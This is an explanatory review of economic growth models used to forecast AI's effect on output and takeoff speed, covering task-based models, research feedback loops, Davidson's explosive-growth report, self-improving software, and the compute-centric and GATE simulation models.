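# Economic growth models as a method for forecasting AI's impact and takeoff speed

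## How a growth model represents AI

An economic growth model is a set of equations that relates what an economy produces to its workers, its capital (machines, buildings, computers) and its technology. Economists built these models to explain why incomes rise over decades. Recently, economists and AI forecasters have adapted them to estimate how much AI will raise output, and how soon.

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 forecasts, dating from March 2023 to September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, estimated by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 percentage points, from GATE, a simulation model built by the research group Epoch AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces a gap of the same size to disagreements over which tasks AI can do, how far institutions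 will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate research.

The two largest entries in Cunningham's list, GATE's 30 and an 18 from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, are total growth rates, so two or three points should be subtracted from each to remove ordinary growth. The other twelve are all below 3. The fourteen estimates are also not independent. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements took a 1.5-point rise in productivity growth from earlier work as an assumption and calculated its effect on output. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund put European numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Most of the models behind the list share a few parts, the simplest of which is the production function.

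### Output, labour and capital

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. A production function ties that output to inputs. The most common one has the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, traditionally about a third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. It therefore includes inventions, better management and anything else that gets more output from the same inputs.

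Suppose that α is one third and the workforce never grows. Doubling the capital stock raises output by 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Adding the same amount of capital again raises output by another 18 percentage points of its original level, and a third addition raises it by about 15. The gains shrink because the same number of workers is using more and more equipment. Wear and tear, however, rises in proportion to the capital stock. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing once it reaches four times annual output, because all the investment then goes to replacing worn-out capital. After that, output per worker grows only if A rises.

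The models therefore treat AI as more than another kind of equipment. The central question in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of this literature, is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. To address that question, a model has to describe the work people do that machines might take over.

### Tasks, and how well one replaces another

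In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) restates it in its simplest form. Workers perform a task until someone automates it; after that, one unit of capital can do what one unit of labour did. If firms assign workers and machines to tasks efficiently, the economy reduces to the Cobb-Douglas function above, where α is now the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines perform. The model represents AI as an increase in α.

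In this model, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of TFP. The multiplier 1/(1−α) exceeds 1 because a more productive economy also invests more. If TFP grows at 1.3% a year, output per worker grows by just under 2% a year when α is one third and by 2.6% when α is one half. For the same reason, some entries in Cunningham's list are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, while Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points are for labour productivity, which also includes the effect of the extra capital.

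Under Zeira's model, two centuries of mechanisation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, yet both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that research creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones, so the automated share of tasks stays constant if the two processes keep pace. Aghion and colleagues explored another possible explanation, which depends on how the tasks combine.

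The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. Consider a clinic that needs two equally important tasks, paperwork and nursing, and starts with one unit of each. Its output is

Y = [½ · X₁^ρ + ½ · X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

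where X₁ is paperwork and X₂ is nursing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of X₁ · X₂. Now let machines take over the paperwork and do ever more of it, while nursing stays at one unit.

| Units of paperwork | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1.35 |

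With σ at 1, enough paperwork can make up for any shortage of nursing, which seems implausible for a clinic. With σ below 1, the amount of nursing sets a ceiling on output, and the first tenfold improvement in paperwork captures most of the possible gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use σ = 0.3 for the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, and economists who expect AI to have small effects rely heavily on such ceilings. But if the former clerks retrain and double the amount of nursing, the ceiling doubles too.

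The split of the clinic's budget also depends on σ. At σ = 1, paperwork keeps half of the budget however cheap it gets, but at σ = 0.5 its share falls to about 1% by the time machines do 100 units. Aghion and colleagues connect this decline to Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP while slow-improving services expand.

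The low σ applies between tasks. Within a single task, a capable machine can completely replace a worker in most of these models, and firms switch when the machine becomes cheaper. So in the same model, machines can easily replace people at particular tasks while output still depends heavily on the tasks that remain.

### Where productivity comes from

So far A has grown for no stated reason. Many of the models that produce large effects from AI add an idea production function, which makes technology the product of research:

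dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. L now stands for research labour alone, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. β measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. Aghion and colleagues write the exponent 1−β as φ, a common notation.

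Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

For g to stay constant, the rise in L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). If research labour grows at rate n, the first term grows at λn a year and the second shrinks at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research labour growing 4% a year, technology grows at 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. In the production function with α at one third, that rate makes output per worker grow at just under 2% a year. This is close to the growth rate of the United States, which has sustained roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

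Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces growth but steady growth needs ever more research effort. If the number of researchers in the example stays constant, growth falls by half after 25 years and continues falling towards zero. A one-time doubling of researchers raises growth only temporarily. Technology at first advances twice as fast, then its growth returns to 1.3% a year, on a path about 25% higher than before. The growth rate rises permanently only if n rises or β falls.

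The 4% growth in research labour is hard to sustain, because research labour can outgrow the population only while a rising share of people go into research. If both grew by 1% a year, technology would advance by only 0.3% a year.

The evidence for a high β comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with the growth it produced. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, which implies a β of 3.4. Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3.

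The estimates vary a great deal by field. In the same early version, β is between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields and only 0.2 for semiconductors. The semiconductor value is low because β divides the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate of progress over the same period. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. Trammell and Korinek point out that such data determine only the ratio λ/β, about one third for the whole economy, and not whether both numbers are high or both are low. Steady growth depends only on the ratio, so the example above would give the same result either way.

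### Machines in production and in research

Aghion and colleagues combined the two parts by applying the task model to research as well as to producing goods. They treat running experiments, analysing data and searching the literature as tasks that machines can take over one at a time.

In goods production, machines perform a share b of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks, and labour over the others. An increase in b spreads the same capital over more tasks and concentrates the same workers on fewer. When σ is below 1 and capital is plentiful, the effect on labour matters more, because the tasks that people do are the scarce ones. Automation then works much like an improvement in labour.

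In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation approaches 100% without reaching it. GDP growth settles at a steady rate, and labour's share of income levels off at about two thirds, even though workers do a vanishing fraction of the tasks. This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, an assumption that Aghion and colleagues themselves consider too extreme. But it shows that nearly complete automation need not produce runaway growth or eliminate labour's share.

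In research, the outcome depends on whether automation is a single step or a continuing process. With σ below 1 and β above 0, automating one batch of research tasks lifts the level of technology and leaves its long-run growth rate where it was. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, growth does rise. With λ = 1 it becomes

g = (n + θ/(1 − σ))/β

At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as 2 extra percentage points of growth in the number of researchers. The formula holds only while machines stay plentiful relative to researchers, and Aghion and colleagues show that this is the case when β is below 1. When β is near 3, technology and capital grow slowly, so fast automation could make machines the scarce input, and growth would then be lower than the formula predicts.

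Machines also change what limits the supply of research effort. In the basic model, that supply depends on the number of people, which does not automatically rise as the economy gets richer. But a richer economy can build more machines. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and some of those machines produce ideas. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The estimate depends mostly on that assumption about software. The chip stock has been doubling about every ten months, compared with the 4% annual growth assumed above for people.

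### Accelerating growth, and what counts as a forecast

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years. Growth is superexponential if the rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 2% a year and its growth rate is proportional to its output, so the rate doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third a little over 6. In the equation, output reaches infinity in year 50, a point mathematicians call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop being accurate by then.

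Superexponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek call the second pattern hyperbolic.

Explosive growth, by contrast, is defined by speed. The usual threshold, from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, is GWP growth above 30% a year. The economy in the example crosses it only in year 47, after decades of acceleration that would mostly have looked modest. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 35% and stayed there would be growing both explosively and exponentially.

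A model can produce any of these paths without its builders expecting it to happen. A conditional projection is a description of what would happen if certain assumptions held, whereas a forecast is a description of what someone believes will happen. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do all work within 20 years, and they also ran one in which it never can. GATE's default settings give growth of 30% by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote (as quoted by Cunningham) "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the United States over the next decade. He expected such growth to take longer and also cited uncertainty about the model. Ranking these numbers beside Acemoglu's, which is meant as an estimate of what will happen, makes people seem to disagree more than they do.

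For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI industry and policy experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public directly what they expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the survey, the respondents included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. These two groups answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US GDP growth of 2.5%, half a percentage point above the typical medium-run baseline. The survey also asked for forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress. Differences over what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects than differences over how fast AI would improve.

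## When automation makes growth keep accelerating

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assessed how likely GWP is to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report, wanted to know whether economics gave it a strong reason to dismiss its own forecasts of advanced AI.

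US output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year for the past 150 years without speeding up, but world growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. In the series Davidson used, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to these data reaches infinity in 2047.

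Davidson explains both trends with one feedback loop. For most of history, higher output meant more food and therefore more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it, and in this period labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. Doubling the number of workers and factories roughly doubles output, since the new factories can use the same designs as the old ones. If technology doubles too, output more than doubles, so growth accelerates unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very quickly. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so labour stopped being accumulable and growth settled at a steady rate.

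If AI could replace human workers, a richer economy could again expand its labour supply by building more AI. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow as population growth slows.

The historical part of this argument is uncertain. In its favour, the economist Michael Kremer found that five regions that had been isolated from each other ranked in exactly the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. But most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, and growth rose faster in that period than Roodman's model predicted. The ancient figures are too poor to settle the matter. It's also possible that a sharper fall in research productivity, rather than smaller families, ended the acceleration. Davidson thinks this less likely because, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept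 responding to output, even with the diminishing returns that economists have measured.

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of more than 10%. Both estimates date from June 2021, before ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, someone who now considers such AI nearly certain by 2100 would put the overall chance at at least one third.

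### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of Aghion's paper on AI and growth, praised the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* but called 30% growth "very unlikely". He first objected to the claim that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. That ratio depends on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03% a year instead of 0.3%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. According to Jones, history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

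Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive but replied by imagining the same debate in 1600. An economist who reasoned as Jones did would have accepted that growth could rise by another 0.3 points but dismissed 3% growth as absurd. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

Jones also noted that at 30% growth a year, income per person rises about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas the average American today has about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation. New equipment and infrastructure would have to replace the old within a few years, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop it. Davidson answered that much of the gain could come without new infrastructure. If everyone in the world consumed what people who spend $1 million a year consume now, average income would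 rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones replied that this gain would come from poor countries catching up, which usually depends on property rights, corruption and political stability. Davidson also argued that political resistance would have to succeed everywhere, since a single region that allowed full automation would eventually dominate world output.

They also disagreed about bottlenecks. Jones noted that self-driving cars replace drivers, but more of them won't get anyone across town faster. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The answers differ because they depend on different values of the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the previous section's clinic formula, Davidson's answer requires σ = 0.67 and Jones's about 0.37.

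By the end, Jones and Davidson disagreed less. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that longer periods of such growth were less likely.

### Automating production or only research

In Davidson's scenario, AI replaces people in both production and research. Trammell and Korinek consider the two separately in the 2025 revision of their survey, and the results are quite different.

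Suppose machines can do every job in production, including building more machines. Output is then roughly proportional to the capital stock, Y = A · K, and capital no longer has the diminishing returns that normally stop it from driving growth. The economy grows exponentially even without technological progress, at a rate that depends on how much output it takes to build a machine and how much people invest. If technology also improves, raising A, growth accelerates.

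Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how fast this could be. In one of their models, technology never improves, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one worker's work and s is the share of output that people invest. Matching the computation of a human brain would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. At that cost an investment rate of 20% is enough, which is ordinary for a Western economy. The weak point is the assumption that AI software will be as efficient as the brain.

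Erdil and Besiroglu also reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. They found that many of these arguments were not quantitative, and they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at "about even".

Natural resources could prevent acceleration without preventing fast growth. In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model where land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income, full automation of production raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. The long-run growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income going to inputs that can't accumulate. With technology growing at 1.3% a year, dividing by 0.05 gives constant output growth of 26% a year, just below Davidson's threshold.

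Automating research alone has less certain effects. If people are still essential in production, output is roughly proportional to A · L, and the machines available for research grow in line with output. Putting those machines into the idea production function in place of researchers gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β) · L^λ

With L constant, growth can accelerate only if λ exceeds β. For the US economy as a whole, λ/β is about one third, so technology would advance more and more slowly. With a growing population, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Technology could still advance rapidly for a while first, as computers added a lot of research effort in a short time.

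These parameters come from human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons they might differ for AI. A research laboratory can run many copies of its best model, while an expanding human profession has to recruit less able people. According to one estimate they cite, correcting for that effect raises λ/β to about three fifths, which is still below 1. Large AI systems might also work together better than separate human brains, or find useful combinations of ideas too large for a person to consider. But some research may need information that only the wider economy can generate, which even a large population of virtual scientists would have to wait for.

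### Software that improves itself

AI research is a special case because the product of the research can do more research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Let A now stand for software efficiency, or how much AI labour each unit of computing power provides, and let C be the amount of computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the research, then

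L = C · A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Better software effectively adds researchers, and growth accelerates only if those extra researchers outweigh the rising difficulty of the next improvement. The table shows how long software efficiency takes to double when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

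| β | First four doublings, in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Singularity after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Ever slower growth |

The exponent λ−β is the same as when only research is automated, but β appears to be much lower in software than in the economy as a whole.

Ord doubts that even a low β would produce a singularity. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in cycles. Developers have to design, train and deploy a better model before it can help build the next one. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement. Growth might accelerate for a while as the cycles got shorter, then continue as a very fast exponential. This could still be disruptive, as Ord notes that running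 AI research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Combining the feedback loops

Software research doesn't happen in isolation. Better chips let the same software do more work, and a larger economy can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine a technological loop, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They use "explosive" to mean superexponential, so growth can meet their definition while still far below 30% a year. Their condition for it is

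fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

The symbols are:

- fY, the share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI performs;
- fS, fH and fA, the same share in software research, in hardware research and in research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy;
- βS, βH and βA, the diminishing returns in each of those fields, with λ set to 1;
- α, capital's share of income, so that 1−α is labour's share.

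To see where the terms come from, suppose that the AI workforce, measured by the work it can do, grows by 1% a year. Research effort in software then grows by fS% a year. As in the semi-endogenous model, the steady growth rate that technology can sustain is the growth rate of research effort divided by β, so software improves by fS/βS% a year. Chips improve by fH/βH% a year for the same reason, and these two terms make up the technological loop.

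The other two terms make up the economic loop. AI workers in production add fY% a year to output once investment has caught up. General research raises productivity by fA/βA%, which the multiplier 1/(1−α) from the task-based model turns into a larger rise in output. The extra output pays for more computers. The sum of the four terms is the percentage growth in the AI workforce that 1% growth in that workforce makes possible. When the sum is above 1, each round of growth supports a larger one.

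With βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the last term is fA/1.86, or 0.54 · fA. The thresholds below assume that AI performs the same share f of tasks in every field it has entered, and none elsewhere.

| Where AI performs a share f of tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.54 · f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 · f | 17% |
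| Hardware research only | 5 · f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 · f | Borderline at 100% |
| General research only | 0.54 · f | Cannot be reached |

The last row matches Trammell and Korinek's finding about economy-wide research. When AI does all software research and nothing else, the condition becomes βS < 1, which is the self-improvement result with λ = 1.

In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The left side of the condition is then about 1.33, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Most of the excess over 1 comes from hardware, where automating 5% of tasks contributes 0.25. In the formula, abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

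The low thresholds therefore depend heavily on βH. The value of 0.2 matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for semiconductors. Trammell and Korinek caution that Bloom and colleagues credit all the progress in chips to semiconductor researchers. If advances in other industries also contributed, the true βH is higher. Raising it to 1 would increase the threshold for all four sectors from 13% to 28%, though the left side in the six-year simulation would still be about 1.13.

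The value of 3.1 for βA, which also matches Bloom and colleagues' work, has little effect here because the last term is small anyway.

βS matters most for software and is the least certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates of λ/β, which equals 1/βS when λ is 1. The central figures include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and they imply values of βS between about 0.5 and 1.2. The ranges around them are wider. One of the vision studies gives 0.4 to 3.6, which allows βS to be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5. With the other values unchanged, the simulated economy would stop meeting the condition once βS passed about 1.5.

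### Efficiency and capability

In all these equations, better software has the same effect as more researchers. Ord argues that the result is an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence. An AI doing research could also make its successors more intelligent, so Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. But unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance could level off on problems whose answers it can't.

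Tadepalli draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same distinction. If quantity can always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single measure of AI progress with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

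When σ between tasks is below 1, research accelerates on fixed computing power only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. So λ > β in software is no longer enough for acceleration, though full automation is no longer necessary if the human share of tasks shrinks quickly.

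Tadepalli estimates a ratio for each condition, which must exceed 1 for the condition to hold. The efficiency ratio compares growth in the efficiency of running AI models, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is close to the borderline value that βS = 1 implies.

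Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate assumes that AI research has a mix of short and long tasks similar to METR's, and that length is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI.

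In 200,000 random draws from the ranges of these inputs, the efficiency condition held in 56%, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Estimates of this rate range from 9% a year, counting only improvements that work at any scale, to more than threefold a year. The model also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both ratios were above 1.

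## Models that put dates on the transition

An economy can meet the conditions for accelerating growth and still take decades to change noticeably if it starts with little AI or invests slowly. To estimate a date, a modeller has to add starting values for computing power, research effort and output, a rule for how much people invest, and a link between computing power and the tasks AI can do, then simulate the economy one step at a time. The link to tasks is the hardest part to estimate, because no economy has yet gone through the change that the models describe.

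### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counted a task as one AI "could" automate if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and had enough chips to replace everyone doing it. The model therefore measures what AI is able to do, and actual use may lag well behind. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At that level, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy.

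The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, the computation that produces an AI system:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, training AI that could do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training AI that could do 20% of those tasks would take 10³² FLOP, so the gap is a factor of 10,000. Better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP but don't change the gap.

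Suppose at first that AI contributes nothing to crossing the gap. One of the four orders of magnitude comes from devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, which can happen only once, so three remain. Software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, which adds log₁₀(2)/2.2, or 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Computation per dollar and world spending on AI chips each double about every three years, and each adds 0.10. The total is 0.34 a year, rising to an average of about 0.4 as hardware research expands. At that average rate, the remaining three orders of magnitude take about eight years. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, one would remain after the one-time gain, and it would take two and a half years.

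The full simulation replaces these fixed rates with a feedback loop. At each step it calculates the size of the largest training run and uses that to determine the share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. When AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output, and unlimited AI labour could raise output by up to another factor of four. Faster research improves software and chips, and economic growth increases spending on both, so the next training run is bigger.

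The model assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can do 6% of tasks. The human labour and equipment in hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. Davidson called these assumptions "hacky" because nothing in the model explains why investors would behave this way.

The simulation adds some bottlenecks to the simple calculation, which lengthen the crossing from eight years to twelve. Automation then shortens it to five. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is below five partly because Davidson rejected draws that implied AI could already do more of the economy's work than it did in 2023, which removed many of the large gaps. The median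 year for full automation was 2043. A version of the model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045.

These simulations also produce explosive growth. Five years before AI can do everything, the median doubling time of gross world product is 8.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Davidson considered this growth too fast because the model assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it is capable. After adjusting for delays in deployment and for possible sudden jumps in AI progress, Davidson kept a median takeoff time of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

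#### How good is the estimate of the gap?

The evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which gives about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two, if it holds far outside the measured range. If AI can learn long tasks only by practising long tasks, the gap could be larger than five. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible. At eight, the simple calculation above gives a crossing time of more than 17 years.

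The model also uses a single number, the gap, to describe the whole range of difficulty, including tasks below the 20% line. Suppose researchers learn that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson assumed, but learn nothing new about the first 20%. The gap becomes seven orders of magnitude. The computation needed to automate the easiest 5% of tasks then falls almost twelvefold, and investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, even though the new information concerned only the hardest tasks. This weakens one of Davidson's conclusions, that a wider gap brings full automation sooner if the computation needed for full automation stays the same. The conclusion is reasonable, because partly capable AI would arrive earlier and speed up research, but the shape of the curve exaggerates the effect.

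Later work has made Davidson's assumption about software look slow. Davidson started with software efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, deliberately slower than most measurements for particular tasks. Estimates published between 2020 and 2024 suggest that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Even 16 months would shorten the eight-year crossing in the example to about six years. Epoch AI's next model kept the gap but replaced the rule for investment.

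### GATE

Researchers at Epoch AI, who had programmed Davidson's model, released their own in March 2025. Their technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked modules for computing power, automation and the wider economy.

In the first module, spending turns into effective compute. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. Buying a few chips doesn't change the price, but if the whole world tries to expand quickly, the cost of each extra chip rises because factories and supply chains can't keep up. Economists call this an adjustment cost. The stock of effective compute, C, changes according to

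dC/dt = g · C − δ · C + I · H · S

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, δ is the rate at which chips wear out, I is spending on new chips and H is the computation they provide per dollar. Better software improves every chip already installed, so g multiplies the whole stock. Better hardware affects only new purchases. Research raises H and S, with diminishing returns and physical limits.

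The second module converts effective compute into automation. Let T be the amount needed to automate everything, Δ the gap in orders of magnitude and f₀ the share of tasks that AI can do at the start. Inside the gap, the automated share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · [1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ]

C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI system, which is only part of the total stock of compute. If f₀ is 4% and Δ is four, each tenfold increase in C automates another 24% of tasks, so the share rises from 4% to 28%, 52%, 76% and 100%. The formula is easy to use, but it assumes that all work lies on one scale of difficulty, that AI moves up this scale at a steady pace, and that enough computing power will automate any task.

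The computing power not used for training goes to running "digital workers". AI systems can also make up for some missing training by spending longer on a task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times more computation per task has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

The third module combines digital workers, human workers, capital and natural resources into output. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise the value of consumption over time. Investment is therefore endogenous, meaning the model calculates it from the expected benefits. The planner knows what AI will be able to do and starts investing long before the returns arrive.

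#### What happens on the default path

With the default settings, GWP grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, considered this growth "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The model's investment figures are also unrealistic. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Raising investment in computing power to even 10% of world output would be about a fifty-fold increase, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025).

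The planner spends so much because full automation would let AI do the work for which people worldwide now earn about $50 trillion a year. Real investors may be spending less because they don't know whether full automation will happen, and because a company that pays for the research may capture only part of the benefit. Potlogea and Ho tested both explanations. Making the planner ignore some of the benefits of research barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced it, but only to 15% of world output. They could not say which missing factor accounted for the rest of the gap between the model and actual investment.

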